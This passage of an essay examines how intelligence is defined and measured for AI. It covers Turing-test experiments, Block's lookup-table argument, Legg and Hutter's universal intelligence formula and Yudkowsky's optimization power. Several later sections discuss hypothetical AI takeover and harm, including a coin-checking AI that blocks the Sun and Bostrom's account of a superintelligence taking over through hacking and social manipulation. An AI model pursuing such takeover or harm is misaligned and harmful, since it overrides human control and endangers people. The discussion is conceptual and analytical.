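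The persona raises the question of who deserves the credit. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail trivially, by admitting it was an AI system. But in UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

A later experiment suggests that this gap has narrowed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finnish and had the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own instructions. These were to use incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid lists, with the aim "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be credible as an ordinary person. The experimenters added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. They had predicted that Finnish judges would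 recognize the machine, because training data contains much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author 23 times, and only 2 of those judgments were correct.

The model passed by the criterion that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance, because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But this criterion is easier to meet with fewer judges, since a real difference may not be statistically significant in a small sample. With 36 judges, the result is compatible with nearly two-thirds of Finns being able to pick out the human. The American result for GPT-4.5 does not have this weakness, because the model did significantly better than the people.

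Sociologists had already used the same game to study groups of people, with an outsider trying to pass as a member. Segersven and Henttonen cite earlier research in which Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had difficulty passing as majority Finns. The game tested them on fine details of how another group talks and lives, much as it tests the machine, so their difficulty was no sign that they lacked intelligence. In another experiment, among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

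Results also change with the medium and the judge. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversation, found that people classified dialogues correctly 73 percent of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45 percent. AI judges can do much better with written dialogues. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues, only one of which was between two people, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right one 78 percent of the time. If passing the test were the definition of intelligence, whether a chatbot was intelligent could depend on whether people or Claude judged its typed conversation. The results are easier to accept as evidence that some machines can hold a short conversation as convincingly as a person, though they leave open what else those machines can do.

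### Lanier's objection

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier doubted that passing the test even shows that the machine has improved. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he argued that the machine may have become smarter, or the judges may have lowered their standards until it seemed smart. He thought people often diminish themselves to make machines seem clever, as when teachers teach to standardized tests so that an algorithm will rate their pupils highly.

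The three-party design partly answers this. A judge with low standards who talks to a single witness may call everything human, but here the judge has to choose between two witnesses. If both seem equally human, the judge will guess and the machine will win half the time. Low standards therefore cannot explain why GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its rounds. They could make a 50 percent result look more impressive than it is, but the judges' success against ELIZA shows that they were paying enough attention to notice a large difference.

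Another part of Lanier's objection still holds. The machine has to match what people do in the game, and that may have become easier to imitate. In the five-minute games, a typical conversation had eight messages, none longer than 300 characters, between strangers who were mostly making small talk. If people have grown used to talking this way, the standard for the machine is lower. Comparing a machine with a person in the same year cannot reveal a decline that affects everyone. Researchers could look for such a decline by having judges read old and new human conversations, or by testing the machine against people who have an hour and something important to discuss.

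Turing predicted a change of this kind, though he did not regard it as a decline. He believed that by the end of the twentieth century people would use words so differently that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Lanier argues that such a change in usage is not evidence about the machines. The opposite habit, of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it, is not evidence about them either.

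### A machine with every answer in store

Block argues that the test would fail as a definition even with a perfect judge who had high standards. He lets his opponents drop the human judge and define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers to any series of remarks. He also lets them assume that they can define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence. This is generous because, as the course text for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* points out, "sensible" is itself a mental notion, closely related to the one it is supposed to define.

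Block then describes a machine that has this capacity and is stupid:

1. There are only finitely many conversations that two people could type in an hour, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed.
2. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which the second speaker's contributions are sensible. To make these convincing, the team might choose the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
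3. The machine stores the conversations that the team has kept. When the interrogator types a sentence, it finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the next line.
4. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types out the fourth. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

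The machine would answer every possible remark sensibly, so it would be intelligent by the definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. The man seems a genius until we learn his method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about, so no definition that mentions only behaviour can be right.

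This also applies to Boring's definition. Someone who memorized the answer key would have the capacity to do well in the test, and so would count as intelligent by that definition. Psychologists prevent this by keeping the key secret or writing new questions, but Block's machine is designed so that no new question would expose it.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ particles. Storing a single answer to each possible remark would save space, but not enough. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations, the interrogator typically sent about four messages. On Block's assumptions, the machine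 would need about (10¹⁵)⁴ = 10⁶⁰ stored answers to be ready for them, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

Block replies that this does not matter. The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so one conceivable case of something that has the capacity without the intelligence refutes it. Likewise, a definition of life that included paper clips would be wrong even if nobody had ever made a paper clip. He adds, with less force, that a smaller machine combining a limited store of answers with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble.

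If passing is only evidence of intelligence, though, it matters that the table, with its 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, could not exist. Any real system that can answer an hour of unexpected questions must use far less storage, so it must work out many of its answers from something more general. Block's argument therefore defeats the test as a definition but leaves it largely intact as evidence, provided that the conversation is long and the questions are hard to foresee.

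The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to define a system as intelligent if it gives sensible answers without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answered that this definition concedes Block's own main point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also found it ambiguous. Some variant of his lookup table might qualify if a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, while people might not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

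Modern language models are not tables of this kind. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of about 405 billion adjustable numbers, or roughly 4 × 10¹¹, which is far too few to store an answer for each of 10⁶⁰ conversations. This doesn't show that the model is intelligent, because Block never specified how much "richness" of processing intelligence requires. He was careful not to require that a machine work as people do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films that we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology was built differently. His argument therefore excludes one kind of mechanism, and researchers still have to find out which others to exclude.

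### Putting consciousness into the definition

Others have wanted more behind the behaviour than the right kind of processing. In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, declared that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He suspected that Jefferson would give way if a machine could defend its sonnet under questioning, for instance by explaining why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing supposed that the "easy contrivance" Jefferson had dismissed was something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet. Block's machine is such a recording on an enormous scale, yet it could also defend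 the sonnet.

The philosopher David Pearce demands more than Jefferson does. What he calls full-spectrum superintelligence includes mastery of conscious experience as well as of logic and mathematics. It would have to understand from the inside what it is like to be other subjects, and to explore kinds of experience that no human has had. Pearce objects that IQ tests ignore nearly all of this. Test-takers solve puzzles alone, although much human success has come from reading other people's minds to cooperate with them or outwit them. In his view, someone who solves the puzzles brilliantly but has no idea what others feel has only part of general intelligence.

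He is asking for two things, and one of them, the ability to take another's perspective, is much easier to test. Researchers can check whether a person or a machine predicts what someone will feel, notices when they have misunderstood, or finds the words that calm them down. IQ tests leave most of this out, as Binet's left out attention and will, but a tester could add it without mentioning consciousness. Jones and Bergen's results are slightly relevant here. Interrogators probed the witnesses' social and emotional qualities in half of the games, but asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that the models had plenty of text about love and the wind on one's face to imitate.

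Pearce would answer that describing an experience isn't the same as knowing it. A person born blind can learn all the physics of light without knowing what it is like to see, and Pearce thinks an unconscious machine would lack this kind of knowledge about every experience. His own theory, which few scientists accept, is that the brain uses quantum coherence to unite its separate processes into one experience, and that ordinary digital computers cannot do this.

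Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, and they reject the idea that experience is something over and above what a mind does. Block, who doubts the theory, explains it with the example of pain. Bodily damage tends to cause pain, which tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and an effort to get away from whatever is doing the damage. If a machine had inner states connected in the same way, a functionalist would say that it was in pain, whatever it was made of. Functionalists need not credit Block's table with mental states, because it has no such network, only a list and a procedure for searching it. They can therefore agree with him that a machine's internal workings matter and still deny that anything is missing once those workings are organized in the right way.

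Block's doubts come from imagining a body that looks and behaves like a person's but has a crowd of tiny people in its head, each carrying out one step of the program. It has the organization functionalists require, but many readers find it hard to believe that it feels anything. The philosopher William Lycan replied that neurons would look just as unpromising to someone small enough to stand among them. These intuitions conflict, and no experiment has yet settled whether the functionalists are right.

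Pearce's definition has a problem regardless of who is right about consciousness. If general intelligence includes conscious experience, then "no unconscious machine is generally intelligent" is true by definition and gives no information about what an unconscious machine could do. Such a machine might still design drugs, win elections for its owner or break into a bank, and we would merely need another word for its ability. The claim "a superintelligence would defeat us" is circular in the same way, except that its definition guarantees that the machine is dangerous instead of ruling the machine out. Empathy can also be built into the definition. If a superintelligence must by definition share the feelings of everyone it affects, it is likely to be kind, but a machine that is merely very capable need not be.

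Pearce is right that these definitions leave out consciousness, since we can't learn from a test score, or from how well a system gets its way, whether it has experiences. Whether a machine has experiences matters for how people ought to treat it, even if it makes no difference to what the machine can do. Pearce believes that it does make a difference, and that no unconscious system could solve certain problems. To make this an empirical claim, he would have to name such a problem and say what counts as solving it, without including consciousness in the criteria. Researchers could then give the problem to a machine.

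## Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence

Pearce wanted a definition of intelligence to cover the processes behind a machine's behaviour, but Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter considered only how well the machine performs, in far more situations than an IQ test or a conversation. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed the definitions of psychologists and AI researchers into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then turned into a formula.

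An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat or a program, and its environment is everything it deals with. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and earns a dollar when it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a number of rounds and change its guess. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment gives the reward. Legg and Hutter set things up this way because a tester can't count on a machine, any more than a dog, to understand spoken instructions.

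### What the symbols mean

The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. The formula uses only the agent's choice of action after each possible history, and nothing about how it arrives at that choice.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never total more than 1.
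- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen computer, called the reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It is 1/2 if the shortest program has one bit, 1/4 if it has two and 1/8 if it has three, so every extra bit halves it.
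- Υ (upsilon) is the final score, the agent's universal intelligence.

K is a standard measure of complexity, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. For the results of a trillion random coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself.

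Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests are scored on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, and 58 gets no credit, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58. A simple environment isn't necessarily easy, though, and an immensely complicated one can be trivially easy if it gives the agent the full reward whatever it does.

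Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left the test for later, but they could still roughly compare some agents. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI would score highest. It is an imaginary agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more credence, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score. They thought human brains might be so specialized for processing sensory input that some learning algorithms already scored about as well.

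### A worked example

Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game and a maze. On our reference computer, the shortest program for the coin game is one bit long and the shortest program for the maze is three bits long, though real environments would need far longer programs. The coin game therefore has weight 1/2 and the maze has weight 1/8. Agent A is good at the coin game and hopeless in the maze, while agent B is mediocre at the coin game and perfect in the maze.

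| | Reward in the coin game | Reward in the maze | Score if the coin game is simpler | Score if the maze is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |

A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.4625, and B scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 1.0 × 1/8 = 0.375, so A is more intelligent. On another reference computer, the maze might have the one-bit program and the coin game the three-bit program. Then A would score 0.1625 and B would score 0.5625, so B would be more intelligent even though neither agent had changed.

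A change smaller than a full swap can reverse the order. A earns 0.4 more than B in the coin game and 0.9 less in the maze, so A leads only if the coin game has more than 2.25 times the maze's weight. The coin game has four times the maze's weight if its program is two bits shorter, but only twice the weight if its program is one bit shorter. If the coin game's program has one bit and the maze's has two, B wins by 0.5 to 0.475.

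Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They pointed out that changing the reference computer can raise K by at most the length of a translation program that lets the new computer run the old one's programs. But a translator of 100 bits could still change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They admitted that agents could change places in the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the computers were simple.

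### How to make doing nothing a sign of genius

Eight years later Hutter helped to prove how bad things can get. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, for any agent that a computer could run, there is a reference computer that puts it within a hair of the highest possible score. This includes the agent that never does anything. The proof goes roughly like this:

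1. Describe an environment that behaves normally for as long as the agent does nothing. The first time it does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is zero for ever.
2. Choose a reference computer on which this environment has such a short program that its weight swamps all the others.
3. An agent that acts now loses nearly all the reward it could have had, so hardly any agent can do better than the idle one.

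Much the same method can give AIXI a low score. Suppose one environment has 99.9 percent of the weight, and in it AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever while every other first move leads to the full reward. Then AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Nobody would choose such a computer by accident, and they call the ones in their proof unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. Markus Müller tried to find out by having computers simulate one another and looking for a stable ranking, but he proved that none exists. One could also require a short translation program between the candidate and some standard computer, but someone would still have to choose the standard computer.

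Dropping the weights doesn't help. Without them, we could say that one agent beats another only if it earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that by this rule no agent is ever beaten. Even an agent that does nothing is unbeaten, because whenever a rival acts differently, some environment rewards doing nothing at that point and punishes the rival.

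*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) avoids the weights by treating environments as voters, each voting for whichever agent earns more in it. If there were only finitely many environments, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow would leave no reasonable voting rule except dictatorship by one environment. That would be a poor measure, because any agent's earnings in that environment can be matched by another agent that replays the same moves while ignoring what it observes. With infinitely many environments, there are rules without a dictator, but mathematicians have shown that none can be written down explicitly. Different rules can also favour different agents, so someone would still have to choose a rule.

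### Choosing environments is choosing tests

Boring's definition left the choice of tests looking arbitrary. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid that choice by including every environment a computer could simulate, but they still had to choose how much each one should count, which raised the same problem. They partly expected this, since they had noted that the makers of human intelligence tests face it when they weight verbal puzzles against visual ones.

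Legg and Veness (2011) built a test based on the formula in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They drew programs at random, one bit at a time, and used each program as an environment. Since every extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, the sampling applies the formula's weights automatically. They ran each environment twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They also had to choose a reference computer, and they considered which abilities different choices would reward. A computer like the programming language Lisp favours agents that are good with lists, and one like Prolog favours agents that are good with logical rules. Very simple computers favour small abstract problems like those in some IQ tests. A complex one could favour three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which is closer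 to the world people live in but much harder to build. They picked a very simple language with eight symbols, and minor changes to it had little effect on their results. This gives some support to Legg and Hutter's hope that simple computers mostly give similar results, but it doesn't show whether a simple computer is the right kind to use.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to favouring simplicity at all. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones, and they note that the best arguments for simplicity in machine learning are practical ones about which methods generalize well from limited data. Their objection is strong if the weights are meant as probabilities, as Legg and Hutter's reasoning suggests. The weights could instead be a convention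 for comparing agents, which doesn't require that belief, but then we need another reason to prefer this convention to its rivals.

Legg himself came to think that one has to choose a reference computer. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in 2023 how his views had changed, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he called it a "free parameter" and an unresolved part of the problem. He now found it most natural to favour environments like the one people live in, because we know that human intelligence is possible and powerful, and because a machine that matched it would transform the economy. This choice is sensible, but it gives up much of the original ambition of defining intelligence without reference to any particular species.

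### Whether this is a dominance definition

The definition is circular in a broad sense, because a more intelligent agent is by definition one that gets more reward. This settles whether being cleverer always helps, which many people would like to keep an open question. Suppose a visibly slow-witted negotiator does better than a brilliant one because others trust him more. Most people would say he gained by being less intelligent. If the same thing happened in enough environments, Legg and Hutter would have to say he was the more intelligent of the two.

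Under this formula, "a more intelligent machine would defeat us" means that a machine would defeat us if it earned more reward than people do, averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. That isn't a tautology, because a machine could do better on average and still lose a particular contest. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

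Our world is also just one of the environments. If its shortest program were 1,000 bits long, its weight would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, so achieving every goal here would add almost nothing to a machine's score. The book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about roads or Earth. Google's car would drive better, though it would do worse in most other environments. A defender can reply that AIXI would learn to drive, which is true if it doesn't crash fatally first. If Legg and Hutter were right to suspect that some algorithms of 2007 scored about as well as people, then machines had matched people on this measure by then without defeating them.

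### Abilities and resources

*Playing Taboo* divides what an agent achieves by the resources it uses, so that having ten billion dollars doesn't make Bill Gates count as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter reject that solution. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. François Chollet, however, later built his own definition around efficiency.

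Legg and Hutter's formula treats money differently, as a forum discussion titled *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* showed. One participant objected that their informal definition would count a gift of a billion dollars as intelligence. Another answered that money is part of the state of the world. In the formula, all agents start a given environment with the same resources. An agent brings only its way of choosing actions, so its wealth and armies cannot raise its score. A formal measure of power would have to count them.

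The first participant then asked about charisma and physical strength, which seem to belong to a person and not to the environment. The reply was that the formula compares algorithms. An algorithm can have social skills, so it can be charismatic, but it cannot have muscles, and any body it controls is part of the environment. This line is harder to draw for people, because their brains are as much a part of their bodies as their arms are.

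Legg and Hutter set no limit on how much computing an agent does to choose its actions. Extra processors can therefore make a machine more intelligent, but the money to buy them would not. They would also call Block's lookup table intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments.

The complaint about the billion dollars is still fair when applied to Legg and Hutter's informal sentence, which leaves out the condition that everyone starts with the same resources. As the first participant pointed out, a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job or country, at any time from 1900 to 2020, which is surely a wide range of environments. Knowing the dates of American presidents helps in far fewer, yet people usually count knowledge as part of intelligence. The informal sentence is the one people quote when they argue about AI. Someone may start by defining intelligence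 as the ability to achieve goals and then imagine a machine that already has data centres, bank accounts and a million copies of itself. Such a machine may well get its way, but much of its advantage comes from resources that the formula would have given to both sides.

The same participant suggested another way to separate intelligence from money and charisma. Intelligence helps an agent choose its plans as well as carry them out, whereas money and charisma mainly help it carry out existing plans. A well-meaning person with a bad plan may abandon it if they become more intelligent, but will probably just pursue it faster if they become richer. This explains why people want to keep intelligence separate, although the distinction is imprecise because money can buy advice.

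### The child who doesn't try

The formula has no separate term for motivation. A child who could solve every puzzle in an intelligence test might find them boring and tick boxes at random. On an everyday view, she is intelligent but isn't trying. Under the formula, she scores as low as a child who doesn't understand the puzzles, so she is no more intelligent. Legg and Hutter considered an agent that doesn't want to use its intelligence, and replied that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

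A low score doesn't show that a machine is harmless. A child who does badly on a test because he isn't trying may start trying tomorrow. Leike and Hutter describe an even more awkward case, a "twin sister" of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible. It has the lowest score of any agent, so the formula ranks it as the least intelligent. Yet its task is exactly as hard as AIXI's, since a pupil who wants to get every question wrong has to know all the answers. It would be as formidable as AIXI in any contest it tried to win. A high score also leaves open what goals a machine would pursue once it stopped receiving rewards.

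### One scale or many

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept something close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition but deny that anyone can turn it into a number. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they say there are an immense number of goals and environments. Someone could list the kinds of task, give each a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but someone else could always produce an about equally plausible list that gave a very different result.

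They argue that people naturally put themselves near the top of the scale because people choose the tasks. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Calling a self-driving car stupid because it failed in a chess tournament would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by our echolocation. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others that seem easy to us. They also point out that predictions of an intelligence explosion assume a single scale, because without one, whatever grows exponentially can't be intelligence.

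Leike and Hutter's theorem supports them, since it shows that even the most principled attempt at a single scale depends on an arbitrary choice. But a defender of a single scale can reply that some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. If agent C earned 0.95 in the coin game and 1.0 in the maze, it would outscore both A and B on any reference computer. No agent beats another regardless of the weights over all computable environments, because some environments reward things like idleness, but one could do so on a list of tasks that people care about. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to requiring this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us, but that prediction doesn't follow from the arbitrariness of the weights.

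A single scale also loses less information if abilities are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant this when they write that such a scale sacrifices a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Researchers can measure whether abilities are as strongly correlated in machines as in people by giving many systems many tasks and seeing how much the rankings change when they weight the tasks differently.

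Weights that are arbitrary in general may be reasonable for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to know whether machines threaten people has a good reason to favor human-like environments, as Legg does, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call this preference anthropocentric and ask why apes should not set the standard. But if we give most weight to persuasion, hacking and weapons design because those abilities would let a machine defeat us, then "more intelligent machines are more dangerous" will be true largely because of the weights we chose.

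## Intelligence as the ability to steer the world

Legg and Hutter's formula averages an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate, so success in the real world hardly counts. A year later, in *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring how far an agent changes the world it is actually in. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which consists of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would produce a vehicle that runs, let alone one as good as the Corolla. The smaller the fraction of arrangements that would be as good, the more "optimization power" Yudkowsky attributes to the designers.

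### Counting in bits

The calculation, which Yudkowsky set out more fully a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*, has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences.
2. Count the outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes. If all outcomes are equally likely, this is the chance that a random pick would have done as well.
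4. Turn the fraction upside down and take the logarithm to base 2, which is the number of times one must double 1 to reach that number. The result is in bits.

With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the scores look like this:

| Outcome the agent got | Outcomes at least as good | Chance of doing as well at random | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Second best | 2 | 1 in 512 | 9 bits |
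| 32nd best | 32 | 1 in 32 | 5 bits |
| 512th best | 512 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 1,024 | Certain | 0 bits |

Each extra bit halves the target, so an agent with 20 bits can hit a target that covers about one in a million possible outcomes. If some outcomes are likelier than others, we have to weight each by its probability without the agent. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can do this exactly outside small, formal problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

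The preferences are a more serious difficulty, because they could make the measure circular. Suppose thirty coin tosses produce a jumble of heads and tails, and someone says that a hidden mind wanted exactly that jumble. The chance of getting it was 1 in 2³⁰, so the mind would have 30 bits of optimization power. By this method, anything that happens would prove that something powerful wanted it. Yudkowsky responds by asking whether the supposed preferences shorten the description of what happened. Describing what the mind wanted means listing all thirty tosses, which takes as long as reporting them, so assuming a mind explains nothing. If a coin always lands heads, the mind's preference is short to describe, but "it always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't assume that anything wanted heads. Describing goals is useful when people can predict the result but not the steps, as when Kasparov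 or Deep Blue plays chess.

The number of bits is also a poor guide to how hard a task was. A commenter on the essay compared two ways of filling a file with ten million zeros and ones. If every digit must be the same, only two files qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a beginner could write the program. Far more files would play as a pleasant song, so producing one scores fewer bits, even though composing is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that it would be the harder task for a mind that could only try files at random. He accepted that impressiveness is a separate and more complicated notion.

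The score also doesn't track how dangerous a system is. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI system whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads the next time someone tosses it. The system can never score more than about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell of solar collectors around the Sun to power endless checks that the coin is gone. The shell would deprive everyone on Earth of sunlight, but the system would still rank among the weakest optimizers possible. A machine that laid out a thousand coins in one exact pattern would score 1,000 bits without threatening anyone.

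The claim that a machine with more optimization power than us would defeat us is therefore false as a general rule, not a tautology, because each agent's score depends on how choosy its own preferences are. Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future couldn't do humanity much harm, but the machine with the coin seems to be a counterexample. He could reply that the machine has great ability and a goal that uses very little of it. In that case, we should measure the range of goals the machine could achieve from its current position, which is what people ordinarily mean by power.

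### Dividing by resources

The economist Robin Hanson commented under the essay that it was not yet clear what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Suppose a president signs an order that secures an outcome that had a one-in-a-million chance of happening by itself. Signing the order scores about 20 bits, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is 19.9. An engineer who works alone for months and finds a one-in-a-million design gets the same score.

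Yudkowsky replied that one should divide the number of bits by the resources used, not equate intelligence with the raw number. This is why he calls intelligence *efficient* optimization. He also needed the division to avoid ranking natural selection above human engineers, since it has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build. By his estimate, natural selection had 3.85 billion years and some 10⁴⁴ experiments. He thought human engineers would do far better with the same time and as many experiments.

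The result of the division depends on what one counts. Suppose the president spends one minute on the order and officials spend 100,000 hours carrying it out, while the engineer needs 1,000 hours and no help.

| | Bits | Bits per hour of their own time | Bits per hour of everyone's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 20 | 1,200 | 0.0002 |
| Engineer | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first method makes the president 60,000 times as intelligent as the engineer, while the second makes the engineer 100 times as intelligent as the president. Hours are also easier to compare than the other resources. The president used legal authority, the engineer perhaps used a computer, and both used money, so a single figure requires a common unit for all of these. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, suggested that a resource is anything that can serve several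 goals and that, when spent on one, leaves less for the others. Money and computing time fit this description, but a president's authority fits it badly, because signing one order leaves the president just as entitled to sign the next.

Economists have a common unit, the market price. Yudkowsky objected that using prices leaves hedge funds to decide what things are worth, and if a society's hedge funds are stupid, it will have bad prices. Prices also can't be used to measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because the economy set them.

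Even with one resource measured in one unit, dividing bits by resources can mislead. A program that guesses at random needs about 1,000 guesses to hit a one-in-a-thousand target, worth 10 bits, and about a million to hit a one-in-a-million target, worth 20. That is roughly 0.01 bits per guess for the first target and 0.00002 for the second, so the same program comes out about 500 times less intelligent because it ran longer. Yudkowsky gave the reverse case, in which one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the work, so it is probably much better designed.

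Hanson proposed that Yudkowsky use the economist's production function, which describes how output depends on each input. One could then ask how much more an agent would achieve with one more unit of computing, or of intelligence, if everything else stayed the same. This handles the president's case better than a single ratio does, because authority can be a separate input and doesn't have to be converted into time. But someone must still decide which input is the intelligence, which Hanson considered a particular challenge. Yudkowsky also pointed out that informational inputs and outputs, such as memories and essays, don't come in interchangeable units.

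He ended by calling his own division "handwaving", a reminder to pay attention to resources. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. This is the most defensible version of the definition. To compare the president with the engineer, we would have to put the engineer in the president's office and the president in the workshop. If each did better than the other in their own job, neither would rank higher.

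### From superintelligence to predicting and steering

Later writers kept the idea but mostly dropped the division by resources. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in a book chapter on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, adopted Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, and called it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. They wanted to separate intelligence from consciousness, and noted that chess programs pursue goals without being conscious. But Yudkowsky had defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. A reader who sees the term used in the newer sense may leave out the division without noticing, and so count a president's army as part of the president's intelligence.

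Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, in his 2014 book of that name, has no formula. It requires a machine to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest, which excludes chess programs because they excel in only one. If the domains include strategy and persuasion, a superintelligence is by definition better at both than we are. This doesn't guarantee that it wins, since a much better chess player can lose after starting without a queen. Bostrom also compares the machine with "humans", and a machine that outdoes every individual politician might not outdo a government of thousands of people who already have the territory, the money and the weapons. He therefore had to argue separately that a superintelligence could take over, which he did by describing skills such as hacking, strategizing and social manipulation and how a machine might use them.

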